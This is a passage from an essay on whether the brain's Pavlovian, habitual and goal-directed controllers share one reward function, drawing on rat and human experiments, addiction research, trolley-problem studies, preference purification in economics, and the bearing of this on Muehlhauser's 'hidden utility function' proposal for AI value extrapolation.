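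People seem to weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman review experiments with a game in which volunteers choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. In the original version, each ship flies to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. After finding treasure on an unusual flight, a volunteer acting on cached values tends to choose the same ship again. A volunteer who plans tends to switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. Most people do some of each.

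Kool and colleagues found no link between planning and reward in this version, either in 1,000 simulated players or in 197 real ones. So they built a new version in which ships always reach their planet and aliens pay varying amounts. Among the 184 people who played it, those who planned more earned more (a correlation of 0.55). In both versions, they then multiplied the payoffs by five on randomly chosen rounds and announced this at the start of each. People planned more on those rounds in the new version, but not in the original. If people simply thought harder whenever more money was at stake, they would have planned more in both.

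This result is hard to reconcile with the rule of Keramati and colleagues. The rule assumes that planning always reveals the true values, so if the stakes multiply the cached values, they also multiply the gain from planning, and the rule predicts more planning in both versions. Kool and colleagues also object that deciding whether to plan itself takes thought, and a person would then have to decide whether that thought was worthwhile. Keramati and colleagues answer that $\text{VPI}$ comes from a short formula and takes much less time than a search. Kool and colleagues suggest instead that people learn from experience how much each controller earns in a given task, and subtract a penalty for planning.

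The experiments show that one reward function *could* produce a mixture of planning and habit, but not that one did, since the experimenters varied only the treasure and the volunteers had little chance to reveal a second reward function. There is also some doubt about what the drawback of planning is. For Keramati and colleagues, it is the reward an animal misses while it thinks, which adds nothing to the reward function. But Kool and colleagues also cite evidence that people avoid mentally demanding tasks unless someone pays them enough to make up for it. If thinking is unpleasant in itself, the reward function has to include a negative number for it. That is still one reward function, but someone who never compares electricity tariffs may then care about money as much as anyone else and simply hate comparing tariffs.

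### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

Dayan's claim is about how the controllers compute. Muehlhauser, then at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, drew a conclusion about which of their outputs people should regard as their own values.

Muehlhauser started from the fact that people break the axioms of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and no assignment of numbers to the three drinks fits all three preferences. People therefore don't act as if they have a utility function. Muehlhauser suggested that this might be because three controllers value things in conflicting ways and all of them affect the choice. A person might still have a hidden utility function, which their choices would reveal if they didn't also use the computationally simpler Pavlovian and habitual controllers. He thought that on reflection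 he might accept an extrapolation of the goal-directed controller's preferences as "my values", and would reject the outputs of the other two as coming from "dumb systems that evolved for their computational simplicity".

He hoped this would help with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about what a very powerful AI should aim for. The AI would work out what people would want, rather than what they currently ask for, if they knew more, could think faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. One hidden utility function would give the extrapolation an obvious starting point, which three conflicting sets of valuations do not.

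Muehlhauser was cautious about this. He put "Maybe" in his title and said that nobody yet knew how the three controllers interact, or whether the goal-directed controller uses anything like a coherent utility function.

The proposal to drop two of the controllers depends heavily on whether all three share a reward function, which Dayan's "even if" leaves open. If they do, habits and built-in responses are only quick ways of estimating what careful planning would find, and a person with unlimited time to think would lose nothing by giving them up. But if those two controllers have rewards of their own, giving them up means losing some of what the person cares about. We would expect the controllers to conflict in either case, so we cannot use the conflict that Muehlhauser started from to determine whether it is safe to drop two of them.

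### Love, friendship and the man on the footbridge

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it was so convenient. He wrote that keeping only the part with the coherent utility function would make his project much easier, but then someone would jump up and say, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

For example, a father gets up when his baby cries. If his goal-directed controller places a high value on the baby's comfort, he would go to the crib even without an urge to do so, and the urge only makes him quicker. But perhaps only the urge gets him up, and his goal-directed controller values a good night's sleep more. In that case, if we extrapolated from his plans alone, we would conclude that he stays in bed.

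Other readers of the post had similar worries. One suspected that his habitual and Pavlovian controllers might be all that had kept him from doing anything ugly. Another pointed out that people may get much of their fun from instinctive actions, so a world built to satisfy their plans might not be enjoyable. Muehlhauser replied that on reflection we would want to redesign our minds so that getting what we want gives us pleasure. He assumes that our pleasures should change to fit our wants, but the reader could equally well argue for the reverse.

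Crockett's account of moral judgement makes Yudkowsky's worry more concrete. It concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a large man's body stops it. People are much less willing to approve of pushing the man off a footbridge than of flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, though in each case one man dies and five live. Crockett proposes that the goal-directed controller compares the outcomes and favours killing one person to save five in both cases. In this account, the habitual controller gives pushing people a negative value because children learn that hitting and pushing lead to tears and punishment, whereas flipping switches has no such history. The Pavlovian controller holds back actions when it predicts something terrible, and physical contact, with its screams and frightened faces, makes the prediction worse.

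Crockett also explains why people object less to killing someone as a side effect than to using his death as a means. Suppose flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track where the large man happens to be standing. People judge this more leniently than the trapdoor. Crockett attributes the difference to a Pavlovian bias in planning. When a search through possible futures reaches something horrible, the mind tends to stop following that branch and to give less weight to everything on it.

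With some illustrative numbers, let each life saved count +1 and the man's death −1, and let everything on a pruned branch count half. On the side track, the man's death and the rescue of the five are on separate branches, so only his death loses weight:

$$5 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4.5$$

With the trapdoor, the rescue happens *because* the man's body stops the trolley, so it lies further along the same branch as his death, and both lose weight:

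$$0.5 \times (-1 + 5) = 2$$

Both options would be worth 4 without pruning, but pruning makes the side track look better than the trapdoor, although the same number of people live and die in both cases.

Crockett fitted this theory to existing findings. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine habitual and goal-directed values, are less likely than others to reject the push. Drugs that enhance the action of serotonin, a brain chemical linked to Pavlovian predictions of harm, make people more likely to reject harmful actions of this kind. Stress, which shifts control from planning to habit, appears to do the same. These results fit the theory, but none of the studies measured the controllers while people were making moral judgements, and other theories might explain the results too.

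If Crockett is right, a person with only the goal-directed controller's preferences would push the man. Some people would accept this. They might say that using your hands rather than a switch obviously makes no moral difference, and that the theory explains why we mistakenly think it does. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is harder to dismiss, since many philosophers have defended it after careful thought.

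A better reply for a defender of the single reward is that Crockett's habitual controller resembles the rat's. Pushing people got its negative value because it usually hurts them, and the goal-directed controller also counts hurting people as bad. Crockett adds that planning can retrain habitual values by simulating actions and their results, so these values need not depend on personal experience of violence. The footbridge is then the poisoned cheese case in reverse. The cached value is right about nearly all pushes but wrong about the unusual one that saves four lives on balance. On this reading, a person who dropped their habits would still care about everyone involved.

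Something similar may be true of friendship. People make new plans for their friends, such as learning to cook without gluten or looking up trains to a town they have never visited. Cached values can't explain this, because nobody has a stored value for an action they have never taken in a situation they have never been in. So at least part of what we call friendship is available to the goal-directed controller. Whether all of it is remains an open question, and this part of Yudkowsky's worry still seems to me unanswered.

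### Whether reflection can be the judge

Muehlhauser's test is what a person would accept on reflection. Reflecting on a habit means imagining where it leads, comparing that with the alternatives and deciding which is better, which is goal-directed control. If the goal-directed controller does the reflecting, we should expect the test to favour that controller's preferences. A habit's cached value contains no reasons that the person could weigh in its favour.

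One reply is that this is true of all reasoning. We can only assess a way of thinking by thinking, and we don't conclude from this that arithmetic is a prejudice. Another reply is that reflection doesn't always favour planning. Someone might decide on reflection never to lie, even when a lie would do more good, because they trust their discomfort with lying more than their ability to predict consequences. Crockett makes the related point that rules help keep us out of trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Since reflection can go against planning, we learn something when it favours planning.

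But reflection can only do this if it draws on more than the goal-directed controller's calculations. Dread at the thought of pushing someone affects a person's thinking and, if Crockett is right about pruning, which consequences they consider. This makes the appeal to reflection less circular, but it also weakens Muehlhauser's conclusion, because several controllers then shape what a person accepts on reflection, and nobody has shown that the result matches the preferences of any one of them.

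Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, is a well-known example of someone who made his choices consistent by reflecting on them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss his response to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Savage had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the prizes as if they were decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

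| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences violate his own axioms. In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the first eleven tickets should matter, and on those Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage then asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

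Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reflection, but they deny that it uncovered a preference he had all along. He had three inclinations that didn't fit together, and he let the one he felt surest of decide. Someone who felt surest about Gamble 4 could have reflected just as carefully and ended up with Gamble 2. People also change their minds about which of their choices were mistakes, which makes it even harder to treat where one round of reflection ends up as the hidden utility function.

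### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues use Savage's case in a wider argument against what they call preference purification. Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices are inconsistent but still want to judge policies by what people prefer. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors without explaining how the agent inside comes to be rational.

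In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, so the difference seems irrational. But it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, or whether the mug has a true value at all.

Infante and colleagues' most developed example is a cafeteria where a customer called Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made the example famous, advise the director to arrange the counter so that customers choose what they would judge best for themselves. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasures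 of cake, but he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If the facts do not settle which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. Removing Joe's limitations may therefore not make his choices consistent.

Muehlhauser's proposal has the same structure, with the goal-directed controller as the inner agent and the other two controllers as the shell. Infante and colleagues consider a version in which the inner agent is the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2. They object that System 2 evolved later than the automatic processes of System 1 and probably came to assist them. There is no obvious reason why a later addition should be able to run a whole life by itself, with complete and consistent preferences. Thoma (2020) calls this argument a powerful critique in a review of a book in which Sugden develops it.

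The goal-directed controller in the last section's equations can't compute anything without a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each situation, so modellers write one down. In doing so, they assume that its preferences are coherent. This does no harm in the lever experiments, because poisoned cheese is clearly worse than none. Similarly, if two suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, Infante and colleagues are content to call it a mistake to pay more. The one-reward view gets much of its appeal from examples like these, but a choice between cake and fruit has no such obvious answer.

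Defenders can point out that experimenters can detect the goal-directed controller by devaluing food and disable it by damaging particular parts of a rat's brain. The controller therefore has the psychological basis that Infante and colleagues find missing in the economists' inner agent. This is a good reply to the charge that no such process exists, but it does not show that the process works from one complete reward function, which the rest of Infante and colleagues' argument questions.

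The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that his defence of purification needs an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for her, but goes on them anyway and regrets them straight afterwards. He argues that we can tell from this that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that a perfect reasoner is at work inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) also criticise his defence in *On the Econ within*. They acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack, but they still think his example needs the inner agent to make sense.

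*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's side by separating two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how people arrive at their preferences, which suggests a faultless reasoner inside the head. Structural rationality concerns only whether their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. On the structural idea, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if someone made her attitudes consistent while changing as few of them as possible. The woman with the sugar binges intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires fruit, so the smallest change that would make her attitudes consistent is to give her the intention to choose fruit.

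This avoids the inner agent, but the repaired preferences belong to a hypothetical, more consistent version of the woman, and they need not have played any part in what she did. There can also be several repairs of the same size. Savage, for example, could have restored consistency by changing either of two preferences. The account may therefore be useful to someone who has to decide what is good for her, but it doesn't support the mechanism claim that one reward function lies behind her behaviour. Infante and colleagues do not object to a doctor fitting a consistent set of preferences to an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers, as long as the doctor does not claim that those preferences exist in the patient's mind.

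### Evolution's standard and the person's

Dayan defends the Pavlovian controller on the grounds that its responses were appropriate over the course of evolution. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and most people have other aims. Someone who enjoys sex and uses contraception is not mistaken about their own reward function, even though they will have fewer descendants. If Pavlovian responses approximate anything, they approximate what helped our ancestors to reproduce, so they serve a person's own reward only where it coincides with reproductive success. Reaching for food serves both when food is scarce, but may serve neither when crisps are always within reach.

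Defenders can answer that evolution shaped the reward function as well. Sugar tastes good because creatures that liked it did better, and pain is bad for similar reasons. Since evolution produced both the reward function and the built-in responses, we should expect them to agree most of the time. This is plausible, but two things with a common origin can later differ, and agreeing most of the time is weaker than sharing one standard.

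Defenders of this view could also concede the point about the Pavlovian controller and hold that the goal-directed and habitual controllers pursue one reward function, while built-in responses bias how the person pursues it. The chick that chases its food away wants the food, but its built-in response is to approach, which moves the food further off. The mechanism claim still holds in this case, because it allows the planner pursuing the one reward function to have faults.

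It is hard to decide which responses to treat as faults. The chick is an easy case because we know what it needs. But a father's urge to go to a crying baby may be as built-in as the chick's approach to a food cup, and if we treat that urge as a fault in how he pursues his reward, we do what Yudkowsky warned against.

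## The view that the controllers carry several rewards, or none

We can call the father's urge to go to his crying baby a fault only if we already know that his plans, and not his urges, express what he cares about. The urge may have its own reward function, which values comforting the baby however much sleep the father loses. He would then have two reward functions that usually agree but sometimes conflict. Or he may get up only because he has done so every night for months, and reward may play no part. The case for several rewards comes largely from research on Pavlovian control, and the case for no reward from research on habit.

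### Wanting and liking

People with a long addiction often go to great trouble to get a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain this by separating two things that the word "reward" covers. "Liking" is the pleasure of having something. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is the pull that makes a thing, or a sign of it, hard to ignore. They use quotation marks because a person can "want" something in this sense without wanting it in the ordinary sense.

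Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, attribute "wanting" to large and robust brain systems that include dopamine neurons, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they had already argued that dopamine neither produces pleasure nor drives learning about reward. The claim about learning conflicts with the view that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, although one signal could in principle drive both "wanting" and learning.

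Researchers measure "liking" in a rat by its face and paws. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar, and gapes when it tastes something disgusting. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, reviews experiments that interfere with the brain regions involved. When one region is stimulated, an animal shows more pleasure in its food but doesn't eat more of it. When another is stimulated, the animal eats more vigorously and works harder for food, but shows no more signs of pleasure. In some older experiments, patients could press a button to send a current deep into their own brains. They pressed it almost continually, but showed little enjoyment and mainly reported an urge to press it again.

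If the two systems can diverge, they could supply two reward functions. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, hold that the goal-directed controller gets its values from an animal's emotional response while consuming something, which is close to "liking". Pavlovian approach would instead follow "wanting".

The last section used repeated experience to test whether two controllers share a reward function, as with the rat that keeps eating poisoned cheese. Someone who has taken a drug hundreds of times has had ample chance to learn how little pleasure it brings, yet the craving persists. The craving seems more likely to reflect a different reward function than an outdated estimate of the same one. A defender of the single reward could answer that the drug still has a positive reward because it ends an unpleasant craving. But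 we would still need to explain the craving itself, and it is hard to explain it by the drug's pleasure.

The difference between wanting and liking also doesn't map neatly onto the difference between Pavlovian and goal-directed control. *Liking versus Wanting* contains a good argument that "wanting" isn't a habit. An addict who can't inject a drug will snort it, and may plan elaborately to get it, so the craving is for the drug and not for familiar movements. The philosopher's everyday example is playing one more game of solitaire while bored with it and quite happy to go back to work. In cases like these a person plans for an aim that they expect no good from, so even the goal-directed controller may not always work from what the person likes.

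### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (a different researcher from Terry Robinson) and Berridge asked whether a sign of something disgusting could become attractive without any new learning. They trained 12 rats with levers that came out of the wall, each with its own sound. One lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution through a tube into the rat's mouth. Another signalled a squirt of brine three times as salty as seawater. A third signalled nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the brine lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

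After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the brine lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

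The experimenters let the rats taste the brine again only afterwards. The rats then showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure at it as on any earlier day. Five days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the brine lever, although they had not tasted such strong brine in the meantime.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that cravings do not come only from remembered pleasure, because these rats had only unpleasant memories of the brine. The experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking" in the way that addiction does, though, because the rats' present "wanting" differed only from their past "liking". More than 80% of them licked or stuck out their tongues when they saw the brine lever, so on the test day they seem to have both wanted and liked what it stood for.

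The group was small, at twelve rats, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped make a metal lever attractive to them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the lever that predicted nothing was also metal. Earlier studies had found related effects. For example, rats short of salt drank more of an almond or banana solution that experimenters had once paired with salt.

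The role of dopamine is less certain. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found much more activity in dopamine-related brain areas when the rats both lacked salt and saw the brine lever than when they only lacked salt. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of those areas, the nucleus accumbens, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. That study measured appetite for salt itself, so the attraction of a sign of salt may still depend on dopamine there.

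### A Pavlovian controller that looks ahead

In the simple Pavlovian model, after each signal, a prediction $v$ moves a little towards the reward that arrives. If a squirt of brine has a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.2, then after 50 squirts $v$ is practically −1. No brine arrived at the start of the test, so nothing could have changed $v$ before the rats first approached. The model therefore predicts that they would back away.

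Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, infer that the rats had learned *what* the lever predicted, not only how bad it was. If a rat expects saltiness, its brain can work out how good saltiness would be for a body that lacks salt. The change can then apply to the brine lever alone, as it did in the experiment. They call this model-based because, like the goal-directed controller, it uses knowledge of which event follows which.

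The gnawing is still under Pavlovian control. The metal lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never brought salt, so a rat that chose actions for their consequences would have had no reason to gnaw it. The rat looks ahead to the outcome but does not compare actions, and its response is whatever evolution has attached to a good or bad prediction.

This looking ahead may be quite primitive. Dayan and Berridge consider Pavlov's idea that a signal comes to share some properties of the thing it predicts. Pigeons, for example, peck differently at a key that signals food than at one that signals water. They also cite an experiment in which rats responded to a new salt appetite even though their neocortex, which one might expect to do the planning, had been removed.

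Nobody has a full algorithm for this controller. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* contains a formula for how the state of the body changes the pull of a signal. For a signal that comes just before its outcome, and leaving out later rewards, it amounts to

$$\tilde v = r + \log \kappa$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the present state of body and brain amplifies "wanting". When the body is as it was during training, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the signal keeps its learned value. Suppose the brine lever has a learned value of −2 and salt deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 55. The logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the lever's pull becomes +2.

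The same $\kappa$ would also raise the pull of the lever that signalled nothing, from 0 to 4, but the rats ignored that lever. So $\kappa$ has to apply only to signals of salt, and the formula leaves out the knowledge the brain needs to tell which signals those are. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped write the formula, agree that it describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

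### Incentive learning

The goal-directed controller sometimes seems slower to take account of the body's needs. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes rats that pressed harder for a salt solution once they lacked salt. But Robinson and Berridge point out that the rat sees the lever just before it tastes salt, so the lever is also a Pavlovian signal. When experimenters reduce the influence of such signals, rats often fail to work for something that would now do them good.

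*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a well-known experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when the animals were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, though sugar water was now a much better prize. Other rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty, away from the lever and chain, clearly favoured the lever. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the rats had to learn from experience how good sugar water was when they were thirsty.

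Burton and Balleine report something similar for basic needs. Young rats deprived of food for the first time ate less than they needed, and learned to eat more only over several meals. In another study, rat pups did not look for food when hungry unless they had previously eaten while hungry.

Researchers disagree about why salt worked at once and sugar water didn't. Dickinson and Balleine think that the goal-directed controller can only use values the animal has learned by experience, while Pavlovian control has more direct access to the state of the body. Daw and colleagues think that tasting the outcome makes the goal-directed estimate certain enough for goal-directed control to take over. Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open.

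*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* offers a third explanation, which is that the two experiments differed in timing. The brine arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared, whereas a rat working for sugar water had to press, walk to the dispenser, open a flap and drink. On this account, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem assign value to predicted bodily events according to the body's needs, but the predictions fade quickly when the event is a few steps away. Dickinson and Balleine's results give this some support. Hunger affected how often their rats opened the flap, the last step before eating, without incentive learning, but it affected how much they pressed only after incentive learning. If this account is right, a single signal of how good things are could explain both experiments without a separate Pavlovian reward.

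Even on Dickinson and Balleine's account, the disagreement between the controllers ends when the rat tastes the outcome. By the test of repeated experience, incentive learning looks like another case of missing information. It is weaker evidence for several rewards than a craving that persists after hundreds of disappointing doses.

### When measures of value disagree

Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever a lot and rarely opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly and opened the flap often. An observer who counted lever presses would conclude that the rats tested full valued food more, while one who counted flap openings would conclude that the rats tested hungry did.

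Dayan and Berridge describe another split. After experimenters made a food worthless to rats, a signal for that food prompted fewer visits to the food dish, but it still made the rats work harder at the action that had once earned the food.

People can also give an observer conflicting rankings, depending on whether the observer measures what they would pay or what they approach. Suppose a customer says on Monday that she would pay £2 for a bowl of fruit and £1 for a slice of cake. On Tuesday she is in a hurry and takes the cake because it is at the front of the counter. Her willingness to pay and her approach rank the two foods in opposite orders. If these measures draw on different controllers with different reward functions, neither ranking is a distorted reading of the other.

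### Two controllers that take turns

An observer can also go wrong with only one measure. For example, an agent might have two controllers with separate reward functions and three options, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Controller 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Each controller determines the choice half the time, at random, and the agent takes the option to which that controller assigns the highest value. The agent therefore picks A half the time and B half the time, and never picks C. An observer who infers value from choice would rank A and B equal and put C last. But C has the highest total value, and each controller values it nearly as highly as its top option.

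An observer could notice that something was wrong by removing options. If the agent can choose only between A and C, controller 1 takes A and controller 2 takes C, so the agent picks C half the time. When B is available again, the share of C drops to zero while the share of A stays at 50%. A softmax over one fixed set of values can't produce this pattern, because adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the other two. Separate rewards can therefore leave traces in behaviour if the observer controls which options are on offer.

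The problem in this example arises because one controller or the other sets each action's value, as in the model of Daw and colleagues, so C might not have the highest value. In models that add up the controllers' values before choosing, it easily would.

Separate rewards could still be a good design. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several bodily quantities near their ideal levels. Some agents learned from a single measure of overall success, while others had a separate module for each need that learned only from its own reward. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs grew, partly because their competing modules led them to explore more. This suggests why evolution might have given animals several rewards. But the researchers judged both kinds of agent by how well they met their needs overall, so they applied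 a single external standard even to the agents with several internal rewards.

### Habits without values

Some researchers go further and deny that the habitual controller has a reward function of any kind. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to the traditional idea that a habit is a link between a situation and an action, and that doing the action is enough to strengthen the link. In their model the habitual controller keeps a habit strength, $H$, for each action in each situation. After every choice it updates the strengths of all the available actions:

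$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \eta\,\big(c(a) - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $c(a)$ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. This is the cached-value rule with the reward replaced by a record of whether the animal took the action.

With a learning rate of 0.2, a rat that presses a lever on three trials in a row has a habit strength of 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. The cached value of going to the tray and finding cheese rises by the same amounts, but the habit strength would rise just as fast if the tray were empty.

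The habitual controller counts every action, whichever controller chose it. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe this as a way of passing behaviour from one controller to the other. For example, the goal-directed controller picks a lever because it brings food, and with enough repetition the habitual controller comes to favour the lever too. In one of their simulations, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the odds reverse after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon learns that B is better, but the habitual controller goes on favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time.

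The model accounts for the main findings about habit. Long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation because the habit strength of pressing does not depend on the food's value. It also makes them slow to stop when pressing no longer affects whether food arrives. The model reproduces the finding that some reward schedules produce habits faster than others. It also explains why people and animals tend to repeat their previous choices whatever the results, a tendency that is hard to account for with cached values.

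The two kinds of habit weaken in different ways. In the poisoned cheese example, a rat with a mixture weight of 0.3 pressed 77% of the time at first, whether its habit came from a cached value of 1 or a habit strength of 1. With a cached value, one mouthful of bad cheese lowers this to 59%. With a value-free habit and the same fixed weight, a bad mouthful does not weaken the habit, because the rat has just pressed again. The habit weakens when the rat declines to press. One refusal lowers the strength of pressing to 0.8 and raises that of doing nothing to 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.6 and the rat presses 59% of the time. If habits are value-free, noticing how unpleasant nail-biting is helps a person quit only if it makes them stop at least some of the time.

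Devaluation experiments can't show which kind of habit animals have, because both kinds persist after the food is devalued. Dayan and Berridge add a third possibility, which they call defocusing. With long training, a rat's prediction of a particular food may become a more general prediction of something tasty. Devaluing that food would then do little to change the prediction, and the rat would keep working for the food without any habit.

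Better evidence comes from experiments that separate how often people do something from how much reward it brings. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a study whose plan was peer-reviewed before data collection. Responses that people had made more often in training showed more habit strength in the test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures of habit that depend on value. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* likewise reports, from models fitted to people's learned sequences of actions, that repetition alone strengthened those sequences. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a similar tendency to repeat actions in people who were planning several steps ahead, and goal-directed control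 had less influence as they repeated their actions.

These results show that repetition matters, but cached values could still exist alongside it. Miller and colleagues argue that habit can be explained without cached values, partly on the basis of brain activity. The activity that tracks planned values largely overlaps with the activity that tracks cached values, and the overlap is in regions that support goal-directed behaviour, not habit. They suggest that both calculations belong to goal-directed control.

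Even if habits are value-free, reward can still play a part in how they form. The person on the sofa may reach for the crisps out of a habit that began on evenings when they were hungry and chose the crisps because they tasted good. In that case, a reward function indirectly helped to produce the behaviour. But habits can also start by accident. Someone who happened to sit on the left of the bus on their first day at work may still sit there ten years later, even if no reward function ever favoured the left. To an observer, both habits look equally like preferences.

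### Putting bodily need into the situation

Defenders of the single reward can reply that the salt experiment involves two situations, because the state of the body is part of the situation. In a footnote, Dayan and Berridge likewise treat hunger and thirst as part of an animal's overall circumstances. One reward function can make brine bad when the body has enough salt and good when it doesn't.

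Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns this into a formula. The body has an ideal level for each thing it needs, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it brings the body closer to that level. If $d_t$ is the distance from the ideal at step $t$, then

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

Suppose the ideal salt level is 10 and a squirt of brine adds 3. A rat at 10 goes to 13, so its distance from the ideal rises from 0 to 3 and the reward is −3. A rat at 4 goes to 7, so its distance falls from 6 to 3 and the reward is +3. The sign of the reward flips although the rule stays the same. It flips back when the rat recovers, and the change in the brine lever's attraction also partly reversed on recovery. The rat only needs to know that the lever predicts salt to respond correctly the first time.

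The formula also gives the animal one overall aim. With the discount factor $\beta$ below 1, the rewards add up to

$$r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \dots = d_0 - (1-\beta)\,(d_1 + \beta d_2 + \beta^2 d_3 + \dots)$$

The animal can't change $d_0$, the distance it starts with. It gets the most reward by keeping the distances after that as small as possible, and those that come sooner count for more. The same scheme covers several needs if $d$ combines the distances for salt, water and food.

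Homeostatic reward explains the salt experiment well, but it makes inference harder, because an observer has to know the state of the body and can't see a rat's salt level. It also leaves incentive learning unexplained. The thirsty rats' bodies needed sugar water, yet the rats did not work for it, so the goal-directed controller must have been using an estimate that differed from the homeostatic reward. If the body's needs define the one true reward function, Muehlhauser's proposal is wrong to start from a person's plans.

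A larger problem is that the reply can explain away any inconsistency. If the situation may include anything inside the agent, it may include which controller is in charge. The agent with options A, B and C then has one reward function, which gives A the highest number when controller 1 is in charge and B the highest when controller 2 is. In that case the reply amounts to the fit claim, which is true of sleepwalkers and thermostats. The reply has content only if its defenders limit the situation to things they can measure independently, such as the level of salt in the blood.

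Addiction tests that limit. People who "want" a drug that they don't like, and wish they could stop, would deny that the immediate result of taking it is good for them. We could treat the brain changes caused by long drug use as part of the situation and assign the drug a high reward in that situation, but a reward function is meant to measure how good an action's immediate result is *for the agent*.

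### Adding the rewards together

The other reply is that several rewards make one. If one controller's reward function is $r_1$ and another's is $r_2$, then

$$r(s,a) = w\,r_1(s,a) + (1-w)\,r_2(s,a)$$

also gives a number to each action in each situation, so it is a reward function too. This is arithmetic, and nobody disputes it. There is even some support for the idea that the brain combines things in this way. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, argue that a model in which habit and goal values jointly build up evidence for each action explains conflicts between them more simply than a model with a central unit that picks a winner.

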